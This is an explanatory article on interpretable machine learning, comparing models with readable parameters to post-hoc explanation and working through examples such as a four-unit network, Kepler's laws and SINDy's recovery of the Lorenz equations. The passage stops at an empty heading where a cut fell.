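# Models with readable parameters and post-hoc explanation: which gives real interpretability?

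## What does it mean to read a model's parameters?

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make learned models understandable to people. A learned model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, or parameters, come from data, not from a programmer. Some use only models simple enough that a person can read the parameters the way a physicist reads the constants in a law. Others train a neural network, whose individual parameters mean little, and then examine it with separate tools. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, describe the usual trade-off: people can easily interpret what a simple model has learned, but such a model captures only simple relations, while neural networks solve much harder problems in ways that are difficult to follow. Advocates of readable models reply that an explanation read directly from the model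 cannot misdescribe it. How far that is true depends on what it means to read a parameter.

### Parameters and architecture

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given its parameters. The parameters are numbers, such as a coefficient or the weight on a connection. Training, or fitting, sets these numbers, usually by adjusting them until the predictions come close to the data. The architecture is the rest of the function, meaning what the model multiplies, what it adds, and in what order. Gambhir and colleagues hold that Newton's law of gravity, which has one parameter (the constant G), is the same kind of object as a language model, which has billions.

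A parameter gets its meaning from its place in the architecture. Gambhir and colleagues point out that Newton's law would be just as easy to understand if G were 1, because the force is proportional to G whatever its value. Physicists can call G the strength of gravity because of this proportionality, and they couldn't interpret the number without it.

### One function, two models

A linear model with inputs a and b has the form y = w₁a + w₂b + c. Training it on clean data from the function y = 3a − 2b gives w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and c = 0. Anyone who knows the form can state the function from these values. Each extra unit of a adds 3 to y, and each extra unit of b subtracts 2.

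A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard neural network, can compute the same function. It passes its inputs through layers of units. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, here the common ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Here is one such network, with four hidden units and no added constants:

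| Hidden unit | Weight on a | Weight on b | Unit's weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| h₂ | −1 | −0.5 | −4 |
| h₃ | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| h₄ | −1 | −4 | 1 |

The network is y = 4·ReLU(a + 0.5b) − 4·ReLU(−a − 0.5b) − ReLU(a + 4b) + ReLU(−a − 4b). It computes 3a − 2b for every input, yet neither 3 nor −2 appears among its twelve weights. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, the hidden units take the values 1.5, 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 6 − 5 = 1. The signs of individual weights can also mislead. The weights from b to h₁ and from h₁ to the output are both positive, so a larger b raises the output along that path, although the overall output falls as b grows.

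A reader can still recover the coefficients. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any z, the first two units together contribute 4(a + 0.5b) and the last two contribute −(a + 4b), which sum to 3a − 2b. Even this short algebra is an analysis of the model, and trained networks rarely contain pairs of units that cancel so neatly.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast with school records from Portugal. Their linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade as 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the student's grade in Portuguese measured from the average. The model predicts 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and each additional point in Portuguese raises the predicted mathematics grade by 0.77. A three-layer neural network cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a high value for one of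 its first-layer weights may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. The network was also given every recorded attribute of the students, while the linear model was given only the Portuguese grade, so the difference in error is not due solely to using a less readable model.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim for readable parameters is that they show the structure of the function with no further analysis. *DualFlexKAN* (2026) comes close to this claim. It presents a variety of Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a neural network that learns a curve on each connection, and promises direct inspection of the learned functions. By contrast, it describes the knowledge in MLPs as spread "holographically" across the weights. Its example is a network trained on y = e^(−x²) + 0.5 sin(3x), whose hidden units come to resemble bell curves and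 sine waves. This is an easy case because there is only one input and the formula is known beforehand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models trained to have most of their weights at zero. It argues that the raw weights are themselves candidates for interpretation and don't first need to be decomposed into other components.

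The weak form of the claim is that readable parameters make analysis easier and more reliable. *PH-KAN* (2026), which fits Kolmogorov–Arnold networks to the energy equations of physical systems, supports something closer to this. Inspecting and pruning the networks (removing parts that contribute little) revealed the structure of the learned energy function. The method did not recover the exact form of another learned component, a matrix in the same equations, and *PH-KAN* suggests that stronger prior assumptions about the physics would probably have helped.

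The strong form fails for any model that a reader has to prune, simplify or run before being able to say what it computes. The weak form is comparative. Testing it means trying to answer the same questions about a readable model and about an ordinary network studied with good tools, then comparing how many answers are correct and how much work they took. Neither form follows from architecture alone. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a structure designed to be understandable does not guarantee an understandable trained network, because the architecture and the learned values together determine the computation.

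### What a reader might hope to learn

Most directly, parameters can show what the model computes. A person who knows that the parameters are 3 and −2 can work out the output for any a and b, including combinations that never occurred in the data.

Ranking a model's inputs by importance requires knowing their units and how much they vary in the data, as well as their coefficients. Recording an input in centimetres instead of metres shrinks its coefficient a hundredfold without changing the predictions. An input with a large coefficient may also vary so little in practice that it hardly affects the differences between predictions.

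The form of a model also determines how its inputs can combine. In y = 3a − 2b, the effect of a is the same whatever the value of b. If the model had a term such as a × b, the effect of a would depend on b. The modeller excluded such terms in advance by choosing a plain linear form, so their absence from the trained model is not a discovery.

Finally, people read a model's parameters to learn about the world. Even a perfect reading gives knowledge about the model, which applies to the world only if the model fits well, the data are sound and the modelling assumptions hold. Freiesleben and colleagues find that even then it reveals associations, not causes, unless one makes further assumptions.

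*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives two medical examples. In the first, the coefficient linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. If frail people get the vaccine more often and also catch flu more easily, a model without those indicators will attribute their extra risk to the vaccine. Both versions of the model are equally readable. In the second, a model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real because doctors treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

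Simulated data allow a cleaner demonstration, since the experimenter knows the true rule. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small MLPs to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. They falsified one network's training records so that many deaths among women farmers over 65 were missing. That network gave the group odds of death about one fifth of those from a network trained on accurate records. An accurate reading of the first network would show that it assigns these women a low risk, which is wrong for the patients themselves. Other networks learned interactions between laboratory values that were not in the true rule. Three networks trained on different random redraws of the same patient set all showed these interactions, so agreement between models did not expose the error.

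### Intrinsic, post-hoc and faithful

Interpretability is intrinsic when it comes from how a model is built, and post-hoc when it comes from analysing the model after training. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) formalises the intrinsic kind. It defines a model as readable if its prediction is a simple combination, such as a weighted sum, of features that a person understands and scores that the model produces. The linear model above is readable, with a and b as the features and 3 and −2 as the scores.

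Lobet and Chiaromonte also argue that post-hoc explanations are bound to be rationalisations. They criticise LIME and SHAP, among other methods. These two popular feature attribution methods alter a model's inputs, observe how its predictions change, and give each input a score for its share in the output. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that using these methods assumes the model contains such scores, which most models do not, and that several sets of scores may fit equally well if inputs are correlated. The second objection is serious, but the first is weaker than it seems. The four-unit network does not store the number 3 anywhere, but it is still a fact about the network that raising a by one raises the output by 3, and anyone can discover this by changing a and watching the output. Being able to read scores directly from a model also does not make them informative. One of Lobet and Chiaromonte's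 own image classifiers built its predictions directly from pixel scores and classified accurately, but those scores located the objects in the pictures hardly better than chance.

Both camps want explanations to be faithful, and faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. The judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable in practice and want researchers to measure it by degrees. They also want intrinsic methods tested for faithfulness. Some researchers had assumed that attention,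 the mechanism by which a language network weighs the words of its input, was inherently interpretable, but later tests cast doubt on that. A linear model is trivially faithful as an explanation of itself, as long as the explanation includes the whole model. Once a reader drops the small coefficients or replaces a curve with a familiar formula that approximates it, someone has to check how well the explanation still matches the model.

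"What the model computes" is ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match as well. "It computes 3a − 2b" is behaviourally faithful to the four-unit network but wrong about the steps, because the network computes a + 0.5b and a + 4b as intermediate steps. The two standards coincide for the linear model, which is a real advantage of readable parameters. Explanatory faithfulness is also harder to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one such proxy, which is to erase the inputs an explanation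 ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes.

### Readable in what sense, and to whom?

Lipton's essay is best known for dividing model transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. Researchers still use these distinctions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

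A model can have one of these properties without the other. The four-unit network is simulatable, since it takes only twelve multiplications and some addition, but it is not decomposable, because nobody can say what a + 4b stands for. In a linear model with 5,000 inputs, each coefficient may make sense, but no one can hold the whole model in mind. Lipton therefore warns that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. They lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and decomposability when their inputs are heavily engineered, meaning that an analyst has built them from the raw data by several transformations. Linear models often need such inputs to compete. Lipton cites work on hospital time series in which they could approach a neural network's accuracy only in this way. The strong claim for readable parameters is mostly a claim that the model is decomposable,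 and it gives little indication of how large a model can grow before a person can no longer follow it.

"Reasonable time" also depends on who is reading, and by late 2026 the reader could be a language model. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from 17,253 raw weights, with no tools, that a network had learned to play the video game Breakout. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated such tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and found mixed results. Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. But when shown parts of three text models, trained respectively on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, it answered "English" all 15 times, which looks more like a default guess than a reading of the weights.

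Liu and Yang tested the limits of this ability. Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to recover a relationship they had planted in networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found a planted interaction in only one of three attempts. Liu and Yang also reordered the hidden units of two smaller networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the list of weights but not the function. Astra reported the same relationships at almost the same strengths, so it was not simply recognising patterns of numbers. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Astra could therefore find out what these networks computed from experiments on their outputs, without seeing the parameters, though the networks were small and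 smooth and had simple planted rules.

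## What counts as interpretable in science?

A scientist may be able to state exactly what function a model computes and still not know why nature follows it. Wetzel and colleagues separate interpreting a learning algorithm from understanding the phenomenon it models, and point out that scientists with an oracle that predicted perfectly would still ask why. Some definitions of interpretability in science require only knowing the function. Readable parameters are not enough under stricter definitions, which also require knowing why nature follows it.

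### Sparsity as the usual meaning

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, found three meanings of "interpretability" in research on equation discovery and symbolic regression. Equation discovery looks for the differential equation that governs a system, often by choosing a few terms from a library of candidates. Symbolic regression searches more freely for a short formula that fits the data. The first meaning, sparsity, is that the expression is compact and made of familiar functions. The second, transparency, is that an analyst can look at the expression and infer its behaviour over a wide range of inputs. The third, mechanism, is that the analyst knows what the expression represents physically.

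Rowan and Doostan sorted 16 papers by these meanings. All 16 relied on sparsity, eight also on transparency, and only two on mechanism. Seven relied on sparsity alone. Few of the papers define the term, so Rowan and Doostan often had to judge from context. The original paper on SINDy, the best-known method of equation discovery, never discusses interpretability explicitly, and they classed it under sparsity because it compares its approach to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They also noted a hint of mechanism in one paper on elastic materials but left it out of their table. The counts are therefore approximate, but no reasonable re-sorting would make mechanism the usual meaning.

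One of the 16, a review by Makke and Chawla, does define the term: "learnable models are interpretable if expressed as mathematical equations". Taken literally, this includes every neural network, including the four-unit network that computes 3a − 2b. Makke and Chawla also require that a person can trace the relation between input and output succinctly, so in practice a model counts as interpretable if its equations are short enough.

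Physicists have good reason to like short equations, since many of their great successes took that form. Rowan and Doostan use the term "sparse reductionism" for the belief behind this preference, that a small set of principles underlies the apparent variety of nature. They adopt it as a working assumption but admit that some complex systems seem to resist it. They object to assuming that a short equation also provides an understanding of what produces it. Simple mechanisms often yield short equations, but nobody has a procedure for getting from the equation back to the mechanism. Scientists knew the short equations for ideal gases for decades without learning from them how molecules behave.

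### The same equation for a beam and a test

Rowan and Doostan imagine an experiment on a beam fixed at one end. An engineer applies a force F to the free end, records the displacement u, and fits the formula u = λ₁F − λ₂F², with both coefficients positive. The formula is sparse, and its behaviour is easy to work out. The predicted displacement rises until F = λ₁/(2λ₂) and then falls. If λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.1, the turning point comes at F = 10, and at F = 20 the formula predicts no displacement. The engineer knows that beams don't do this and will trust the formula only for smaller forces. The engineer can also recognise the first term as the ordinary linear response of an elastic material and the second as the effect of the beam stiffening as it bends.

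Now let F be the hours a student spends studying and u the student's test score relative to the mean. The coefficients and the curve are the same, and a reader can still calculate everything about the function. But the reader has no theory of what λ₂ represents. The turning point is also harder to judge, because a score that falls after ten hours could be an artefact of the fit or a sign of exhaustion.

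The difference lies entirely in what the reader already knows. Rowan and Doostan conclude that an analyst who can interpret both terms of the beam formula has little of fundamental interest left to learn from it. Researchers can guarantee an interpretable result by limiting the library to terms whose mechanisms they know, but then the method can find only those mechanisms.

Rating models by type doesn't capture this difference. Wetzel and colleagues score the intrinsic interpretability of learning methods from one to five, giving linear regression a five and neural networks a one. Both formulas above come from a linear regression on F and F², so both would score five.

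### A short equation and a long one

The next example concerns a substance whose concentration c varies with position x and time t. Suppose equation discovery returns

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄ |∂c/∂x| c = 0.

A specialist recognises the terms with λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ as advection (a flow carries the substance along), diffusion (the substance spreads out) and reaction (it forms or breaks down). The last term is unfamiliar, but a reader can still describe its effect. If λ₄ is positive, the substance disappears fastest where its concentration is high and changes steeply. The process that would cause this is unknown. Rowan and Doostan argue against dismissing the term as an unphysical mistake, because anyone who can tell in advance which terms are meaningful has ruled out discovery.

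They set this beside a formula that Fuhg and colleagues obtained with a sparse neural network, for the energy Ψ that a rubber-like material stores when deformed:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 log[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 · (1 + e^(0.755I₁))^0.515 · (1 + e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1] − 6.686.

Here I₁, I₂ and J are standard measures of deformation. Rowan and Doostan call the formula interpretable because its physical meaning is clear: it links deformation to stored energy. They think nobody can interpret the mathematics by inspection, but a patient reader can work out some of it. With the other quantities fixed, a larger I₁ always raises the energy and a larger I₂ always lowers it. J appears in one term that raises the energy and another that lowers it, so finding its net effect takes a calculation.

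These cases lead them to define a learned model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model that can be derived this way. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer takes classical thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives it from more basic principles. Scientists measure an empirical component rather than derive it, but they know its place in the theory. Examples are Newton's constant G and the relation between force and deformation in a given material.

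Under the empirical clause, a model's role matters more than its form. *Explainable AI* (2026) describes a similar strategy, in which researchers restrict a learned model to one physical role, such as modeling the Reynolds stresses, which represent the average effect of turbulent fluctuations on the larger flow. The energy functions that *PH-KAN* learned also have this kind of role.

The clause is broad, however. Rowan and Doostan say that the stored-energy model would remain interpretable even as a general neural network with no sparsity. Knowing that such a network represents energy does not help an engineer see where its predictions go wrong. They resist making the ability to see this part of interpretability, because no model, however simple, is guaranteed to hold beyond the data. That is true, but the readable form of the beam formula exposed its absurd prediction at large forces, and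 they concede that a black box might have hidden the problem. Readable parameters still have this practical value in a model that serves as an empirical component, although the definition does not include it.

### Kepler's laws before Newton

Four of the 16 surveyed papers present Kepler's laws as the example of what equation discovery should achieve. In 1609 Kepler published the first two, that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus and that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third, published in 1619, relates a planet's orbital period T to a, half the longest diameter of its orbit, by T² = ka³. If T is in years and a is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, k is 1. For Jupiter, at 5.2 times the Earth's distance, the law predicts an orbital period of 11.9 years, which matches the observed period.

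Kepler could read this law perfectly but did not know why it held. He did not even have the modern concept of gravitational force with which to look for a reason. Newton supplied the reason nearly 70 years later. The derivation is short for a circular orbit of radius r. A planet of mass m moving at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r to stay on the circle, and the gravity of a sun of mass M supplies GMm/r². Setting these equal and substituting v = 2πr/T gives

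T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

Newton's law of gravitation implies Kepler's third law, T² = ka³, with k = 4π²/GM. The derivation gives k a meaning by showing that it depends on the mass M of the central body. It also extends the law, since Jupiter's moons follow the same formula with Jupiter's mass in place of the sun's.

Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, Kepler's laws became interpretable only when Newton derived them, although the equation and the value of its constant had not changed. Interpretability in this sense depends on how a model relates to the physics known at the time, so inspecting the parameters cannot show whether the model is interpretable.

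Recent experiments with neural networks show why scientists might want such a demanding standard. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) studied a model trained on planetary orbits that could generate long orbits accurately. After further training to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which differed between slices of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that built-in assumptions, such as smoothness in space, could steer a transformer (the type of network behind language models) towards a coherent account. The transformer learned a Keplerian model, based on the geometry of the orbit, when it received a long history of the trajectory, and a Newtonian model, based on local forces, when it received a short one. A model can therefore predict orbits well whether it has learned Newton's account, Kepler's, or no single coherent law.

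### Can a new law be interpretable?

If interpreting a model means deriving it from basic principles, the principles themselves cannot be interpretable. Rowan and Doostan accept this and conclude that interpretable discovery belongs to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework. The early reception of Newton's theory fits their view. Huygens thought gravitational attraction absurd, and Leibniz tried to explain it by a fluid he called aether. Physicists eventually grew used to reasoning with force and gravity, and Rowan and Doostan think this familiarity takes the place of interpretation.

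Machine learning has so far seldom tested this conclusion. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that equation discovery has mostly succeeded in rediscovering known equations for isolated systems. Gambhir and colleagues ask whether explainable machine learning has explained anything novel, and they answer "not yet" for high-energy physics.

Rowan and Doostan argue that sparsity is still useful because it allows later interpretation. Suppose that nobody yet knows about advection or diffusion, and that one method returns the equation ∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² = 0 while another fits a deep neural network to the same data. By their definition, neither result is interpretable. But a theorist could later derive the equation. If no substance appears or vanishes, the concentration c changes only through the flux q, the amount passing a point per unit of time, so ∂c/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0. If a current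 carries the substance at constant speed v while it spreads at a constant rate D, then q = vc − D ∂c/∂x. Substituting this gives the discovered equation, with λ₁ = v and λ₂ = D. It is hard to imagine a derivation that ends in the nested functions of a deep network. This argument applies only to expressions that somebody might derive, and Rowan and Doostan doubt the value of sparsity for empirical components.

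*AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this later step. The system takes a formula and an incomplete theory, both written as polynomial equations, and searches for a missing assumption that would make the formula derivable. It found explanations for Kepler's third law and other formulas after the researchers had removed key assumptions from the theory. This supports the case for readable formulas, because the method needs an explicit equation to work on.

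The same work also shows that a derivation is easier to find than it looks. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, a theory contains x² = ay², the data fit b²x² = az², and nobody can measure y. Combining the two equations gives a(z² − b²y²) = 0, so the theory yields the formula if a = 0, if z = by, or if z = −by. Each assumption provides a derivation, and nobody can tell from the formula which assumption is true. Rowan and Doostan avoid the problem by admitting only principles that a field already accepts, but this requirement also excludes new laws.

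### Structure and scientific content

Rowan and Doostan's definition merges interpretability with explanation, and they come close to acknowledging this. They compare it to Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, in which scientists explain a regularity by showing that it follows from more general laws, and they borrow Philip Kitcher's idea that good explanations unify many phenomena. *What is Interpretability?*, a philosophical paper on neural networks and medical AI, attributes much of the confusion in machine learning to researchers using "explainability", "understandability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. It argues that four familiar accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to any other scientific phenomenon. Merging the terms leaves no word for what Kepler's readers already had, a formula whose behaviour they fully understood.

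Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings. It concerns the form of the function and needs no knowledge of the subject. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding with existing scientific knowledge. It comes second because a physicist has to identify some component or behaviour of a model before relating it to physics. They illustrate the difference with the formulas astrophysicists use for the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies. These are simple functions with parameters calibrated on simulations. Astrophysicists know how each parameter changes the density curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

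Most of the disagreement about the five examples disappears once the questions are separate:

| Example | Is the formula short? | Can a reader tell how it behaves? | Does it connect to known physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Study hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transport equation | Yes | Largely | All but the last term |
| Stored energy | Only beside a typical network | In part | Yes, as an empirical component |
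| Kepler's third law before Newton | Yes | Yes | No |

The surveyed papers mostly use "interpretable" for the first question. Gambhir and colleagues use it for the second and "explainable" for the third, while Rowan and Doostan reserve "interpretable" for the third. Readable parameters give at least a partial answer to the second question, but they help with the third only if someone supplies the relevant physics.

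The two sides disagree substantively about new laws. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a genuine discovery must be highly interpretable and highly explainable, whereas Rowan and Doostan say that a new basic principle cannot be interpretable at all. Suppose that symbolic regression on gravitational data returns the potential energy V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³. A physicist working before general relativity would recognise the first term as Newton's and see that the second matters mainly at short distances. Gambhir and colleagues describe three possible responses: blame the method's measure of simplicity, trust the model less, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete. General relativity does add a term in 1/r³. The earlier physicist could not have derived it, but could have connected it to known physics as a departure from Newton's law. Explainability is a better standard for discovery because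 it requires only some such connection, which can come in degrees and can begin before a derivation exists.

Gambhir and colleagues also treat both properties as modelling choices with drawbacks. They describe the familiar trade-off between simplicity and power, and a second one in which a more explainable model can fit fewer kinds of data. A fast substitute for a slow simulation may need little interpretability, because it is meant to reproduce the simulation's output, but its users must still know the physical conditions under which it works. They advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will do with an interpretation, including which surprising results would count as a bug and which as a discovery. Otherwise researchers can too easily accept an expected coefficient as confirmation and explain away an unexpected one.

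### Deriving interpretability from symmetries

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to turn interpretability into conditions that one can check mathematically. They define it relative to a user who has a vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies, and limited capacity for reasoning. They express the conditions as symmetries, which specify how a model must respond to some changes and which changes must not affect it.

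The model's concepts must match the user's. If enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", the model's score must rise too. The output must also depend only on these shared concepts, so a change that affects none of them, such as a different background, must not affect the output. Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who can follow only linear functions, this means that f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every δ. The function c² fails this test because the right side equals c² + δ².

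Each symmetry yields a constraint that a designer can add to the training objective or build into the architecture. In the experiments of Barbiero and colleagues, the training objective enforced the symmetries only approximately and only on data like the training data, while a suitable architecture enforced them for all inputs. Researchers can also use the constraints to audit existing models. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether the predictions of Qwen2.5, a language model, depended on the reasoning it wrote out alongside its answers. It scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (none). Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labelled concepts, did much better. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of those concepts, which is still too many for a person to inspect directly.

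These conditions do not require a mechanism. For the beam formula, the averaging test gives u(F) − λ₂δ², so the formula fails for a user limited to linear functions and could pass only for one who can also follow quadratics. The study-hours formula gets the same result, since teachers have clear concepts of hours and scores. The approach thus formalises understanding of the function, which is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability, and adds an explicit account of who understands it.

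Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, but their evidence does not fully support this. A language model that predicted text from concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a component that can use information outside the concepts, closed most of the gap. With the residual switched off, their best model fell back to roughly the level of the concept-only one. A user can isolate and read the interpretable part, but much of the accuracy comes from the residual.

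In a comparison of existing methods by Barbiero and colleagues, three kinds of model with readable parameters fail all three symmetries: linear models, neural additive models (which add up a learned curve for each input) and weight-sparse transformers. The researchers object that linear and additive models assume their inputs already match human concepts. The other two symmetries depend on the same match, so the models fail those too. This objection is fair for a model whose inputs are pixels, but too harsh for one whose input is a force in newtons, where the measurement itself defines the concept. In weight-sparse transformers, sparsity limits how the model computes but doesn't determine what its components mean, so a person could trace every remaining connection and still not know what the connected parts represent.

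## What can be read from sparse equations and additive models?

The case for readable parameters is strongest for sparse differential equations and additive models, two older kinds of model. The first is a sum of a few named terms, and the second is a sum of curves, one for each input. In both cases, a person can state the function that training produced. It is harder to know whether a different equation or set of curves would have fitted the data just as well.

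### How SINDy finds an equation

In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a method for finding f in systems of the form dx/dt = f(x), where x represents the measured quantities. They assume f is a sum of a few simple terms.

The analyst starts with measurements of x at many moments and the derivatives dx/dt, which usually have to be estimated from the same measurements. The analyst then chooses a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, x² and sin x, calculates the value of each term at each moment, and uses linear regression to fit the derivatives as a weighted sum of the terms. Ordinary least squares would give almost every term a nonzero coefficient, so SINDy sets coefficients smaller in magnitude than a threshold λ to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats until the list of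 terms stops changing.

Three measurements are enough to follow this by hand. Suppose the true equation is dx/dt = −2x, and the noisy derivatives at x = 1, 2 and 3 are −2.1, −3.9 and −6.1. With the library 1, x, x² and a threshold of 0.5, the steps are:

1. The first fit gives −0.7 − 1.2x − 0.2x². The x² term is below the threshold, so SINDy removes it.
2. The second fit gives −0.03 − 2.0x. Now the constant is below the threshold and goes too.
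3. The third fit gives −2.01x, and nothing more changes.

The constant looked large in the first fit only because it offset errors in the other two terms. With a threshold of 1.5, SINDy would have deleted every term in the first round, including the true one, whose first estimate was only −1.2. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that too high a threshold removes key dynamics. Noise can also make the estimate for a false term larger than that for a true one. Thresholding may then discard the true term and keep the false one, as *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) points out. Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing λ by testing on held-out data and looking for the point where further terms add little accuracy.

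Because coefficients depend on units, switching x from metres to centimetres can also push a genuine x² term below the threshold.

### The Lorenz equations

The best-known test of SINDy uses the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection with chaotic solutions:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz.

Brunton and colleagues simulated the system with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, took about 100,000 samples, and added noise to the derivatives. The library held every product of x, y and z up to fifth order, which makes 56 candidates for each equation and 168 coefficients in all. SINDy kept seven of them, and they were the right seven:

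| Equation | Term | True coefficient | Recovered coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | x | −10 | −9.9996 |
| dx/dt | y | 10 | 9.9998 |
| dy/dt | x | 28 | 27.9980 |
| dy/dt | y | −1 | −0.9997 |
| dy/dt | xz | −1 | −0.9999 |
| dz/dt | z | −2.6667 | −2.6665 |
| dz/dt | xy | 1 | 1.0000 |

Besides predicting the next value, a reader can use this table to find the steady states, where all three derivatives are zero. Away from the origin, the first equation gives y ≈ x and the second gives z ≈ 27, which agrees with the true value ρ − 1. Brunton uses the same table in the lecture slides *Machine Learning for Fluid Mechanics* to argue that interpretable models should be low-dimensional and sparse. The stricter definitions of interpretability, however, require more than sparsity.

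The test was favourable because the noise affected only the derivatives, not the measurements of x, y and z, and the library contained every true term. As Brunton and colleagues increased the noise, SINDy began to select the wrong terms before the coefficients became very inaccurate. A reader therefore cannot take plausible coefficients as a sign that the terms are right.

### Different equations that fit the same data

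Brunton and colleagues also applied SINDy to a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular train of vortices. They reduced the flow to three variables, x and y, which describe the oscillation, and z, which describes a shift in the average flow. Researchers took decades to reach a theory of this flow, and that theory has quadratic terms such as xz. SINDy returned such terms when the data included the flow's approach to its regular state. Without that data, it returned an equation in x and y with cubic terms.

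Once the flow has settled, z = x² + y², so the term xz has the same value as the cubic term x(x² + y²). Distinguishing the two forms therefore requires data from outside this state, where z and x² + y² are unequal.

A pendulum shows a milder version of the problem. Gravity pulls it back with a force proportional to sin x, where x is the angle in radians. For small angles, sin x is very close to x − x³/6. At x = 0.5, about 29 degrees, the two are 0.4794 and 0.4792, a difference of about 0.0003. A 1% measurement error would be nearly twenty times larger, so noisy data from small swings cannot distinguish the two forms. At x = 2.5, sin x is 0.60 while the cubic is −0.10, which wrongly implies that gravity would push the pendulum further from its resting position.

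In *AutoSINDy*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) applied SINDy to a simulated damped pendulum that reached 2.7 radians. With only polynomials in the library and their usual threshold, SINDy returned a cubic equation whose solution diverged when they started the pendulum almost upright. A lower threshold added a fifth-power term, and the new equation predicted an ordinary trajectory very well but was less accurate from the almost upright start. A still lower threshold let in 36 terms, and the equation failed even on the ordinary trajectory. When the library contained a sine, the same fitting procedure returned −5.01 sin x − 0.252v for the acceleration, where x is the angle and v is the angular velocity. The true coefficients were −5 and −0.25.

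An equation with this kind of mistake can still predict well. In another of Basiri and Nicholson's systems, the true damping term was v cos x, which is almost proportional to v when the swings are small. Their method chose v instead in 118 of 160 runs. In 117 of those runs, the wrong equation still accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the derivatives on a new trajectory. Anyone reading the equation would wrongly conclude that damping does not depend on the angle.

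### Correlated terms

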